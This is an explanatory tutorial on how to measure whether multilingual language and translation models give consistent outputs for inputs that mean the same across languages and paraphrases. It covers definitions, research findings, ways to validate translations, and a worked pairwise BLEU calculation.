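# Measuring whether a multilingual model gives consistent outputs for inputs that mean the same in different languages

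## What the test measures and what it needs

A multilingual model is a language model or translation system that handles several languages with one set of parameters. It can give different answers to the same question in different languages. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi played for. In English and Spanish, the model answered Paris Saint-Germain, which was correct according to the researchers' answer key. In Chinese and Japanese, it answered FC Barcelona, his former club.

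GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and some newer models do much better. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no questions from Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Excluding refusals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Anthropic's Claude on 93.8%, and the model from the French company Mistral on 50.0%.

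Both examples use the same kind of test. The tester gives a model inputs that mean the same thing, collects the outputs, and scores how much they agree.

### Definitions

Synonymous inputs are inputs with the same meaning, either translations of each other or paraphrases within one language. They differ in surface form, which is the words, word order and language used to express the meaning. Prediction consistency is how much a model's outputs agree for synonymous inputs. When those inputs are in different languages, it is called cross-lingual consistency.

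Consistency is easy to confuse with accuracy and with robustness to surface variation. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Robustness to surface variation means that output quality does not fall when the wording or language of an input changes but its meaning stays the same.

The ideal of consistency fits in one line. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let T be any change that keeps the meaning, such as a translation or a paraphrase. A perfectly consistent model satisfies

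f(x) = f(T(x))

for every x and every such T. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of training models on relations between their outputs, call this property invariance. They also split it into two relations, one between the inputs ("these mean the same") and one between the outputs ("these are equivalent"). Whenever the first relation holds, the second should hold too. A real model will satisfy this on some pairs and break it on others, so a tester averages over N pairs:

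consistency = (1/N) × Σ s(f(xᵢ), f(T(xᵢ)))

Here s is a function that scores how well two outputs agree, for example 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A poor choice of T or s can make the test misleading, regardless of the model. If T shifts the meaning, the outputs may rightly differ. If s gives 1 only to identical strings, harmless differences in wording will count as failures.

The formula does not use a correct answer, so the test works where no answer key exists, as with the Swiss votes. For the same reason, the score cannot detect an error that the model repeats across languages, and a program that answers "yes" to everything satisfies the equation.

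The invented outputs below show how agreement and correctness come apart.

| Task | First output | Second output | Same meaning? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia, asked in English and Spanish | Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Both |
| The same question | Sydney | Sídney | Yes | Neither |
| The same question | Canberra | Sídney | No | English only |
| The same question | Sydney | Melbourne | No | Neither |
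| Translate one sentence into English, from French and from Dutch | The doctor arrived late. | The physician came late. | Yes | Both |

A model that answers "Sydney" and "Sídney" is consistent but wrong. The two translations about the doctor are both right, but they share few words, so a score based on word overlap would be low.

*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an invariable model as one that gives the same answer to the same question, whether right or wrong. Some researchers regard counting consistent wrong answers as a defect in the measure. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which studies how models judge factual claims, instead uses a one-way score, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. A model therefore gets no credit for judging a claim incorrectly in both languages. However,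 this score makes English the standard and excludes claims that the model judges correctly only in the other language. It is closer to robustness than to prediction consistency as defined here.

Accuracy and consistency are defined separately, but their scores tend to rise and fall together. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent. This holds for questions with one right answer, but not for translation, where good outputs can differ. A rise in consistency may therefore reflect only a rise in accuracy, so a tester has to separate the two.

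A model can also be robust without being consistent, because averages can hide differences on individual questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions in English and gets questions 1 to 6 right, then answers them in Spanish and gets questions 5 to 10 right. Its accuracy is 60% in both languages, so its average quality has not fallen. But it is right in both languages on only two questions, and its answers to the other eight must differ. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes this problem for paraphrases, where models often answer one wording correctly and fail on another, and standard evaluation can hide this instability on single items.

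If a model's accuracy differs between languages on the same questions, at least some of its answers must differ too. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. The larger models were more accurate, but the accuracy of several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably by language. This is evidence of inconsistency, though the accuracy gap gives only a lower limit on its extent.

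### One output language or several

How a tester compares outputs depends on what language they are in.

Suppose a model translates the same sentence into German, once from Italian and once from Dutch. Both outputs are in German, so the equation f(x) = f(T(x)) applies unchanged, and the tester can compare the two texts directly using pairwise BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two outputs share.

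In question answering, the model normally replies in the language of the question. Even a perfect model will then produce different strings, such as "Germany" and "Alemania". The equation becomes

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

where T′ is the matching change to the output. If T translates the question into Spanish, T′ translates the answer into Spanish. Pres and colleagues use the term equivariance for relations of this form. The tester now has to decide whether texts in two languages mean the same, and the method for deciding can make mistakes of its own. A fixed set of possible answers removes most of the difficulty. In the Swiss test every usable answer came down to yes or no, so the comparison was simple even though the prompts were in four languages.

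Giving the same answer in every language may not be the right goal for some questions. Someone asking in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs a different answer from someone asking in French, even though the questions are exact translations. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) finds two stances in medical research. Some researchers hold that clinical correctness does not depend on language, so any divergence is an error. Others hold that answers should adapt to differences in health systems and treatment expectations between cultures. Much of the work that takes the first view uses answers from physicians in one country as the key for every language, without asking physicians elsewhere. In open-ended tasks such as summarising or creative writing, variation may be harmless or even welcome. The goal fits best when a question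 has one answer that does not depend on where the user lives.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "language consistency" in another sense, to mean the share of responses in the requested language, whether or not they are correct. A language identifier checks each output. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model Qwen-3-32B scored 45.17% on this measure when the whole prompt was in the target language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, the score fell to 8.35%, while accuracy rose from 51.77% to 60.50%. A model could score 100% while giving a different wrong answer in every language, so the measure is useful as a check before comparing outputs but does not measure whether their meanings match.

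### Origins in translation research

The test grew out of work on zero-shot translation, in which a model translates between two languages without having trained on paired sentences in them. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one model on many language pairs and started each input with a marker naming the output language. A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could then produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish.

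This suggested that the model represents sentences with the same meaning in a shared way, whatever their language, though nothing in the training guaranteed it. Al-Shedivat and Parikh (2019), in *Consistency by Agreement in Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, defined such a guarantee. A model is zero-shot consistent if, when its expected error on the worst direction with training data is below some small number ε, its expected error on the worst zero-shot direction is below a bound κ(ε) that shrinks to zero as ε does. Low error on the trained directions then implies low error on the untrained ones.

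The definition concerns error, while agreement between outputs is part of the training method. Given an English sentence and its French translation, the model translates both into a third language, say Spanish, and training rewards it when the two Spanish versions agree. The training objective also includes ordinary translation accuracy on the trained pairs, because two identical bad translations would satisfy agreement alone. Al-Shedivat and Parikh proved that, under mild assumptions, a model that does well on this combined objective is zero-shot consistent.

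They tested the method on United Nations documents in English, Spanish and French, with no Spanish–French pairs in training. The average BLEU score between Spanish and French, here measured against human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 36.21 to 38.78. The average for the trained directions barely changed (50.75 before, 50.64 after). Translating between Spanish and French in two steps through English still scored slightly higher, at 39.47.

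In *Improving Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation with Universal Representations and Cross-Mappings*, Gu and Feng (2022) later used the phrase "prediction consistency" for a model's behaviour on sentences that mean the same in different languages. In their ideal case, the model gives any possible output z the same probability after either of two such sentences x and y, so p(z|x) = p(z|y). This is stricter than f(x) = f(T(x)), because two inputs can lead to the same most likely translation even when the output probabilities differ.

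Researchers were also studying paraphrases within one language. Tiedemann and Scherrer (2019), in *Measuring Semantic Abstraction of Multilingual NMT with Paraphrase Recognition and Generation Tasks*, tested whether translation models recognise English paraphrases without training on them. They began with a model trained on versions of the Bible to translate between English and French. They then added 16 languages, first one at a time and then all together, while keeping the English data fixed. For each model, they measured the perplexity of an English sentence when the input was an English paraphrase of it. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text high probability.

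On 998 held-out Bible verses, every added language lowered the perplexity. Breton, with by far the least data, helped least. The model with all the languages reached 7.23, close to the 6.05 of a model trained directly on English paraphrases. On 3,873 pairs of everyday sentences from Tatoeba, an online collection of translations, adding languages still helped, but the model with all of them had a perplexity of 42.63, about the same as models with one extra language.

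Tiedemann and Scherrer read the drop in perplexity as a sign that training on more languages makes a model rely more on meaning and less on wording. But part of the drop may come from learning to follow the marker for the output language. The English–French model often ignored this marker, because the input language nearly always determined the output language during training, and it produced French when asked to paraphrase English. The experiment also measures only how probable one synonymous sentence is given another. This is narrower than prediction consistency, because it doesn't compare the outputs that the two sentences would produce.

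### Why people want consistent outputs

The most common reason for measuring consistency is to check whether a model serves speakers of different languages equally well. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude in six languages, opens with the question of whether a Romanian speaker gets as good a response as an English speaker. Xing and colleagues likewise want people of any language background to have access to good information. Consistency is only a partial test of this, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. Testers therefore also need to check the quality of the responses in each language.

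Predictable behaviour is closer to what the score measures. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that users naturally expect consistency and that high-stakes uses require it. Diskind and colleagues value it independently of accuracy because other software may be built on top of a model. A developer who has tested a system in German would like the results to hold in Italian. But a model's answers can differ greatly between languages. The Mistral model answered yes to 17% of the Swiss votes in German and to 82% in Romansh. The size of this gap is uncertain because the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 responses. If refusals counted as no, the figure would be about 48%, still far from 17%.

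Researchers also hope to use consistency to learn how a model stores facts. If a model gives the same answer in twelve languages, it may store the fact once and use it in all of them. Xing and colleagues interpret their consistency score partly in this way, as a sign of how uniformly a model stores knowledge. Agreement alone is not enough evidence for this, because the model could also have learned the fact separately in each language.

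### The order of the test

A full test runs in this order:

1. Choose inputs that mean the same, and check that they do.
2. Collect the outputs and compute their agreement, with a measure that suits the output: pairwise BLEU for translations into one language, other measures for answers from a fixed list or in free text.
3. Separate the agreement from what accuracy and chance would produce anyway.
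4. Run controls, above all the same test on paraphrases within one language, to see how much the outputs vary when the language stays the same.
5. Decide which claims about the model the score supports.

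## Choosing inputs that mean the same

If the inputs to a consistency test differ in meaning, a model can answer every one correctly and still look inconsistent. This can happen even when people have translated the inputs carefully.

MGSM is a widely used set of 250 school maths problems, professionally translated into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts. The German version leaves out the "not", so a model that reads both versions correctly will give two different numbers. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found several errors like this, including other German problems in which "round" had become "round up" and "5 less" had become "5 times less".

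They also measured how much the errors affected accuracy. On the original data, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. About 10 points of the gap came from the script that extracted the answers. In French, two thousand can be written as 2.000, and the script treated the dot as a decimal point. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. It also raised the English score by 2 points, because some English questions were wrong or ambiguous. The remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250. The same errors would also lower a consistency score.

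The method used to repair translations may have made the gap between languages look slightly too small. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. If models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the original question. This could replace a correct translation that models find hard. It also misses errors that don't stop models from answering correctly. One translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still gave the right answer, and only a manual check revealed the mistake.

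### Where the inputs come from

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translation of one test set | Every item exists in every language | Isolated errors that nobody notices |
| Intersection of bilingual test sets | Reuses existing human translations | Two translations can match the shared language but not each other |
| Machine translation | Cheap, and covers many languages | More errors in languages with little training data |
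| Human paraphrases | Natural wording | Expensive to collect |
| Model-written paraphrases | Cheap, with many versions of each item | Small shifts in meaning |

Suppose one test set pairs English sentences with German translations, and another pairs English sentences with French ones. A tester can make an intersection of the two by using any English sentences that appear in both to match German sentences with French ones. But nobody has compared the German and French directly, so the matched sentences may differ in meaning. For example, "Are you ready?" could be correctly translated as "Bist du bereit?" in German, addressed to one friend, and "Êtes-vous prêts ?" in French, addressed to a group.

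The quality of machine-translated inputs can vary a lot by language. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google Translate to translate English questions into 16 languages. Human checkers compared 100 pairs per language and judged that the meaning was the same in 98% of the Spanish pairs but only 83% of the Amharic ones. A lower consistency score for Amharic would therefore partly reflect worse translations. The checkers were four computer science students proficient in English and translation tools, so these percentages are uncertain.

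A tester can avoid most translation errors by building questions from a few fixed templates. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic and arithmetic puzzles in seven languages. In one puzzle, the model tracks a merchant's wealth through a long series of trades. A computer fills in new names and numbers each time, but a prompt uses only about five templates on average. Native speakers compared every template with the English and also read five complete prompts per puzzle. All four models tested still did worse in some languages, which is good evidence that translation errors don't explain every gap. However, such puzzles cover little of what people ask models to do.

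### Synonymy depends on the output language

The German and French sentences above are interchangeable if the model has to translate them into English, but not into a language that distinguishes one listener from several. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (Bremerman, Ren and May, 2022) defines a natural asemantic variation as a change to a sentence that wouldn't affect its translation into a given target language.

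Formally, take a source language 𝒳 and a target language 𝒴, and group their sentences into paired clusters:

Xᵢ = {xᵢ¹, …, xᵢⁿ} and Yᵢ = {yᵢ¹, …, yᵢᵐ}, where xᵢʲ ⇔ yᵢᵏ for every j and k.

The symbol ⇔ means that each sentence is a reasonable translation of the other. Any two sentences in Xᵢ are then natural asemantic variations of each other for the pair 𝒳, 𝒴. All the sentences must be natural and grammatical, so they can't contain typing errors. A cluster may split if the target language changes, because the new language may express a difference that the old one could not.

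Their main example is the Japanese sentence *kanojo wa watashi ni hon o kaeshimashita*, "she returned the book to me". A speaker can replace the polite verb *kaeshimashita* with the plain form *kaeshita*, or replace *watashi* ("me") with the masculine *ore*. Another version suggests that returning the book was a favour. English has no concise way to express these differences, so all the versions can have the same English translation. Korean also marks politeness on the verb, so a model translating into Korean should probably treat the polite and plain versions differently. A tester who expected identical outputs would penalise good translations.

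To get many such variations, Bremerman and colleagues used STAPLE, a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo. Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* that the data come from exercises in which Duolingo shows learners an English sentence and grades their translations against a list of accepted answers. For "is my explanation clear?", the Portuguese list includes "minha explicação está clara?" and "a minha explicação é clara?". Bremerman and colleagues used the accepted answers as inputs and the English sentence as the expected output.

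Mayhew and colleagues give an average of about 300 accepted translations per English sentence, but in the training data only two of the five languages are close to that, Japanese with 342 and Korean with 280. Portuguese has 132, Hungarian 63 and Vietnamese 56. These numbers depend partly on how much work went into each list, so they don't measure how many ways a language has of saying something.

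The dataset weights each accepted translation by how often learners used it, because many never appeared in the learner responses that Duolingo collected. A tester who ignores the weights will test many rare wordings, which can be harder for models. For example, the translation model M2M-100 correctly translated a Portuguese request beginning "por favor" as "Please don't wake her up now." When the request began with the less common "por obséquio", which also means "please", the model produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now." Both inputs are valid, so this is a real inconsistency, but a score based on rare wordings doesn't measure how the model handles everyday ones.

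Bremerman and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, because translators disagree about which sentences are equivalent. A tester can still apply their definition by asking, for each pair, whether the difference between the inputs should change the output. For a question-answering test, this means checking whether both wordings should get the same answer.

### Validating paraphrases

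*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a detailed procedure for checking English paraphrases:

1. Generate several versions of each question. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received instructions to change either the structure (for example, by reordering clauses) or the tone (for example, by making the question more formal).
2. Remove near-copies. Count the words that the two versions share and divide by the length of the shorter one. Drop the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more.
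3. Ask a model judge whether the two questions are interchangeable. GPT-4.1-mini also did this job, answering only yes or no.
4. Check that each version implies the other. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, had to pass the pair in both directions with a threshold of 0.75.
5. Have people audit a sample. Five annotators judged whether about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing".

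An invented example is the question "Which country won the 2010 football World Cup?" The version "Which country won the football World Cup in 2010?" contains all eight words of the original, so its overlap is 1.0 and the second step removes it. "Name the nation that took the 2010 World Cup in football" shares five of the eight words, giving 0.625, so it stays. "Which nation reached the final of the 2010 World Cup in football?" also stays, with 0.75, although it asks something different. The third and fourth steps should catch it. A drawback of the overlap rule is that it removes paraphrases that change only the word order, which are also valid tests of surface form.

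The annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Agreement on the other two datasets was between these figures.

Even with 92.4% agreement, many questions can have a bad paraphrase, because each GSM8K question had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement was a real change of meaning and the errors were independent, the chance that a question had at least one bad paraphrase would be 1 − 0.924⁸, or about 47%. This matters most for scores that count a question as inconsistent if any answer differs. The true effect is probably smaller, since errors may cluster on a few questions and a changed meaning doesn't always change the answer.

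Another weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could make the same mistake twice. A stricter version also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. Agreement with the annotators on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%, while the average number of paraphrases per question fell only from 8.4 to 7.3. By the same calculation, about 16% of questions would then have at least one bad paraphrase. The paper's main findings held under the stricter check.

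### Testing whether translation errors explain the result

Word overlap can't show whether a question and its translation mean the same, so cross-lingual tests need other checks. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate its own test inputs from English into German and Chinese, and from those languages into English. The two tasks were to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model gave the same answer before and after translation in 63% to 86% of cases, depending on the task and languages, compared with 98% to 99% when it received the same English input twice.

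One study tested whether poor translations caused the model's inconsistency by using BLEU to compare its translations with existing human ones. If they did, items with low BLEU scores should have been less consistent, but the correlation between BLEU and consistency was never above 0.09. When only items with a BLEU score of at least 50 were kept, consistency rose by three points or less in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Chinese to English on the implication task, where it rose from 72% to 80%. Those translations had the lowest BLEU scores overall, and only 10.5% of them passed the cutoff.

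These two checks are limited because BLEU measures shared words, and a translation that loses only the word "not" can still score well. Ohmer and colleagues therefore also read English–German disagreements, covering all 329 on the first task and 664, or half, on the second. They found no explanation other than the change of language in 78% of these cases on the first task and 86% on the second. The rest involved possible ambiguity, poor translation or similar problems. In one case, "film stars" could mean either famous actors or that a film features certain people, and the German translation could keep only one of these meanings.

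Removing every doubtful case would raise consistency on the first task from 84% to about 87%. On the second task, consistency would rise from 74% to about 77%, if the half of the disagreements checked by hand was typical. Translation problems therefore explain only a small part of the inconsistency between English and German. The result may not hold for languages that the model translates less well. The manual check covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistranslations that made two answers agree.

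Instructions are also part of the input. On the implication task, accuracy fell from 71% to 50% when the sentences stayed in English but the instructions were in German. Native speakers had written the German instructions, and other German wordings caused a similar problem. Jain and colleagues kept the answer-formatting rules in English for every language, so that trouble following them would not affect the comparison. This makes the puzzles easier to compare but less like real use, where people usually write the whole prompt in one language.

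### Questions with different right answers

The right answer can depend on where the user lives, as with the earlier question about calling an ambulance. The number is 119 in Japan and 15 or 112 in France. A model that answers 119 in Japanese and 15 in French may be making a sensible guess, but the guess would be wrong for a French speaker in Montreal, who should call 911.

When the answer to a question depends on the place, the tester can name the place in the question. For example, "Which number do I call for an ambulance in Japan?" has the same answer in every language. Questions about prices, laws, school systems and public holidays also need to name the place.

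Questions about words are harder to fix. The answer to "How many letters are in the word *house*?" is five, but the answer to a Spanish version that asks about *casa* is four. The tester has to keep the English word in every version or drop the question. Names can also cause trouble. Jain and colleagues point out that some cultures treat the surnames "Banerjee" and "Bandopadhyaya" as equivalent, while others use "Robert" and "Bob" interchangeably. To avoid the problem, they replaced names with codes such as A1234.

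A tester should therefore check separately whether two questions have the same meaning and whether they have the same right answer. Xu and colleagues had reviewers check both for the Amharic questions. The meaning matched in 83% of pairs and the right answer in 88%, presumably because some small changes in meaning did not affect the answer.

### Questions found by searching for failures

Xu and colleagues weren't trying to collect typical questions. They wanted to find questions that models answer correctly in English but not in another language. Their method starts with an ordinary English question and its translation. A model then adds text that fits the topic and hints at a wrong answer, without changing what the question asks. Five models answer both versions, and the pair receives the score

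V = E² − T

where E is the share of the models that are right in English and T is the share that are right in the other language. If all five are right in English and wrong in the other language, the score is 1. The search keeps adding text to the highest-scoring pairs and collects those that score above 0.8.

This produced 6,713 pairs across 16 languages. Ten models got nearly all the English questions right, but most lost more than 50 percentage points on average in the other languages. The search selected questions that models failed, so a large drop was guaranteed, at least for the five models that guided it. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where several of the researchers work, could give the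 opposite impression by reporting that most models performed 50% worse than in English.

The search made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' comparison. In the four languages they compared, translating ordinary questions without adding text produced no pairs that met their criterion. Adding text without searching worked for 2% to 7% of questions, while the full search worked for 13% in French and 59% in Japanese. The choice of models guiding the search also mattered: GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chinese questions fell by nearly 30% when other models guided it, and by 58% when GPT-4o was one of the guiding models.

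A search for failures also tends to pick up mistranslations, since a mistranslated question is likely to get a wrong answer. This may be one reason so many of the Amharic pairs failed the human check. The Spanish pairs had few such errors, so the search did find real gaps between languages. Its results are useful for studying how models fail, but estimating how often they fail requires a random sample of questions chosen before anyone has seen the models' answers.

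### Checklist

Before running the test:

- Decide which output language the test will use, and ask whether each difference between the inputs should change the output in that language.
- Choose the items before seeing any model's answers, or state clearly that they come from a search for failures.
- Name the country, date or unit wherever the right answer depends on it.
- Have someone who speaks both languages compare the translations directly, including the instructions. If the items come from an intersection, compare the two translations with each other as well as with the shared language.
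- For paraphrases, remove near-copies and use a judge other than the model that wrote them.
- Audit a random sample from every language, and report the error rates for meaning and for the right answer separately.
- Test the answer-reading script on the number formats and numerals of every language.

After running it:

- Read a sample of the disagreements and record how many have another explanation, such as ambiguity or a bad translation.
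- Read some of the agreements too, because a mistranslation can also make answers match.
- If you correct any items, apply the same checks to the items that models answered correctly, and report the scores from before and after.

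## Computing pairwise BLEU between translations

Pairwise BLEU compares two of a model's translations with a score that researchers designed for comparing machine translations with human ones.

### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU as a quick, cheap substitute for human judges, who could take weeks or months to evaluate a translation system. BLEU compares a candidate text with a reference text, normally a human translation, by counting the short word sequences they share.

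The calculation first splits both texts into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. A sequence of n tokens is an n-gram, so "the book" is a 2-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Single-word matches measure shared vocabulary, while matches of longer n-grams also depend on word order.

Simple precision is easy to inflate. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" with the reference "The cat is on the mat". Every candidate word occurs in the reference, so the precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so p₁ is 2/7.

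Precision falls steeply as n grows, because long sequences rarely match exactly. BLEU combines the four precisions using their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), because single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average.

A very short candidate could still score too well. The candidate "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains those two words in that order. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the candidate's length in tokens and r is the reference's length, then

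BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the full score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU is meant for a whole test set. It adds up the n-gram matches, n-gram counts and lengths of all the sentences before computing the precisions and the brevity penalty. Papineni and colleagues warn that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgments. For example, a translation containing "East Asian economy" loses many matches if the reference has "economy of East Asia".

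Single sentences cause another problem, because a candidate that shares no 4-gram with the reference has a p₄ of zero and therefore a BLEU score of zero. Smoothing replaces such zeros with small positive numbers. With exponential smoothing, the first precision that has no matches becomes 1/(2 × the number of n-grams of that length in the candidate), and the 2 doubles for each further precision with no matches. Smoothing rarely affects the score for a whole test set, which nearly always contains some matches of every length.

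### The pairwise procedure

Gu and Feng used BLEU to measure the prediction consistency of translation models. Their procedure needs a parallel test set in three languages, such as German, Italian and Dutch:

1. Choose one language as the output language, for example German.
2. Translate the Italian sentences into German and save them as file A. Translate the Dutch sentences into German and save them as file B. Line 1 of both files should now have the same meaning, and so should every later line.
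3. Compute BLEU with A as the candidate and B as the reference.
4. Swap the files and compute BLEU again.
5. Average the two scores.

As a formula, with the candidate written first:

pairwise BLEU(A, B) = ½ × [BLEU(A, B) + BLEU(B, A)]

Gu and Feng then repeated the procedure with Italian and Dutch as the output languages. The score for translation into German does not use the German sentences in the test set, but a tester can use them as references to measure the quality of the same outputs.

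### A worked example

The three sentences below are invented outputs for illustration:

- A: She returned the book to me.
- B: She gave the book back to me.
- C: She returned the book to him.

Counting the full stop as a separate token, A and C have seven tokens each and B has eight. A and B share six single tokens ("She", "the", "book", "to", "me" and "."), three 2-grams ("the book", "to me" and "me .") and one 3-gram ("to me ."). They share no 4-gram, so p₄ needs smoothing.

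| | A against B | B against A | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 6/7 | 6/8 | 6/7 |
| p₂ | 3/6 | 3/7 | 4/6 |
| p₃ | 1/5 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| p₄ | 0/4, smoothed to 1/8 | 0/5, smoothed to 1/10 | 2/4 |
| Geometric mean | 0.322 | 0.271 | 0.643 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 27.9 | 27.1 | 64.3 |

The pairwise score for A and B is the average of 27.9 and 27.1, or about 27.5. Scoring C against A gives the same result as scoring A against C, so their pairwise score is 64.3. This is more than twice the score for A and B, even though A and C differ on who received the book.

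BLEU counts the same matches whichever text is the candidate, because it clips each n-gram's count to the smaller of its counts in the two texts. Only the texts' lengths can make the two scores differ, and their effects partly cancel. A is shorter than B, so when A is the candidate, matches make up a larger share of its n-grams, but a brevity penalty also lowers the score.

### Gu and Feng's experiment

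Gu and Feng used translated TED talks from IWSLT 2017, a translation competition. They trained their models to translate between English and each of German, Italian, Dutch and Romanian, with about 220,000 sentence pairs for each direction. Every training pair included English, so all translation between German, Italian and Dutch was zero-shot.

To build the three-way test set, they kept only the sentences common to the German, Italian and Dutch test sets. This works well when the test sets come from the same talks. According to WIT3's *IWSLT 2017* (2017), the data distributor's page, the test sets for translation between Dutch and German and between Romanian and Italian all come from the same ten talks. Matching sentences across languages can preserve most of a test set. *One Source, Two Targets* (2021) matched English, German and French sentences from an earlier IWSLT test set and kept 1,168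 of about 1,305 lines.

The experiment compared four ways of training the same kind of model:

- The baseline used only the ordinary translation objective.
- Sentence alignment also penalised differences between the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation.
- Contrastive learning pulled the representations of matching sentences together and pushed those of unrelated sentences apart.
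- Gu and Feng's own method added two objectives, one for similar representations and one for similar predictions.

Their pairwise BLEU scores for the three methods with extra objectives were:

| Training method | Into German | Into Italian | Into Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alignment | 21.79 | 21.92 | 20.67 | 21.46 |
| Contrastive learning | 23.47 | 21.52 | 21.09 | 22.03 |
| Gu and Feng's method | 23.60 | 23.33 | 21.48 | 22.80 |

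For translation into Italian, the baseline scored 20.79, 2.54 points below Gu and Feng's method. Gu and Feng conclude that their method improves prediction consistency.

The translations also improved, which complicates this conclusion. Gu and Feng report ordinary BLEU against human references for each direction. The average over the six directions between German, Italian and Dutch is 17.4 for the baseline, 18.1 for sentence alignment, 18.7 for contrastive learning and 19.1 for their own method. The three methods in the table are in the same order on both measures, so some of the extra agreement may come from more accurate translations.

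The method with the better reference score doesn't always have the better pairwise score, though. For translation into Italian, contrastive learning scored higher than sentence alignment against human references (18.7 compared with 17.8) but slightly lower on pairwise BLEU (21.52 compared with 21.92). The table gives no margins of error, so the 0.4-point pairwise difference could be noise. The reference scores also come from the full test sets, which include some sentences that aren't in the three-way set.

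### Choices that change the score

Pairwise BLEU can be calculated over a whole test set or averaged over single sentences, and the two methods can give different scores. If the pairs A–B and A–C made up an entire test set, pooling their counts would give a pairwise BLEU of 43.6, while averaging their sentence scores would give 45.9. Without smoothing, the A–B pair would score zero and the average would fall to 32.2, but the pooled score would stay at 43.6. Gu and Feng compared whole files, whereas Bremerman and colleagues compared sentences one at a time, so their numbers are on different scales.

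**Averaging the two directions.** Some researchers use the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score, instead of the ordinary average. This usually makes little difference because the two scores are usually close. For A and B, both means round to 27.5. If every sentence had 20 tokens in one file and 22 in the other, the two scores would differ by only about 0.3%. Even with 10 and 20 tokens, the lower score would be only about 19% below the higher one. Scores of 20.0 and 16.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 18.1 and a harmonic mean of 17.8.

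**Tokenisation.** Splitting the example sentences only at spaces would turn "me." and "him." into single tokens. The score for A and B would fall from 27.5 to 20.1, because they would share fewer n-grams. The score for A and C would rise from 64.3 to 76.0, because their only difference would be in the last token.

The effect is smaller on real test sets but still matters. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output after processing the text in several common ways. For German to English, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. That 1.8-point range is larger than the 1.34 points between the lowest and highest averages in Gu and Feng's table. Ignoring capitalization raised the 33.0 to 34.2.

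Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary text and does the tokenisation itself. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster program for scoring single sentences during training, still calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published results. But SacreBLEU can't make scores comparable across output languages. Gu and Feng, for example, scored Chinese by character and most other languages by word. A pairwise BLEU of 30 in Chinese would not mean the same amount of agreement as 30 in German.

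**Decoding.** A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the decoding settings determine how it turns these into a translation. Gu and Feng used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial translations at each step, with a length penalty of 0.6, which affects how strongly the search favours short or long outputs.

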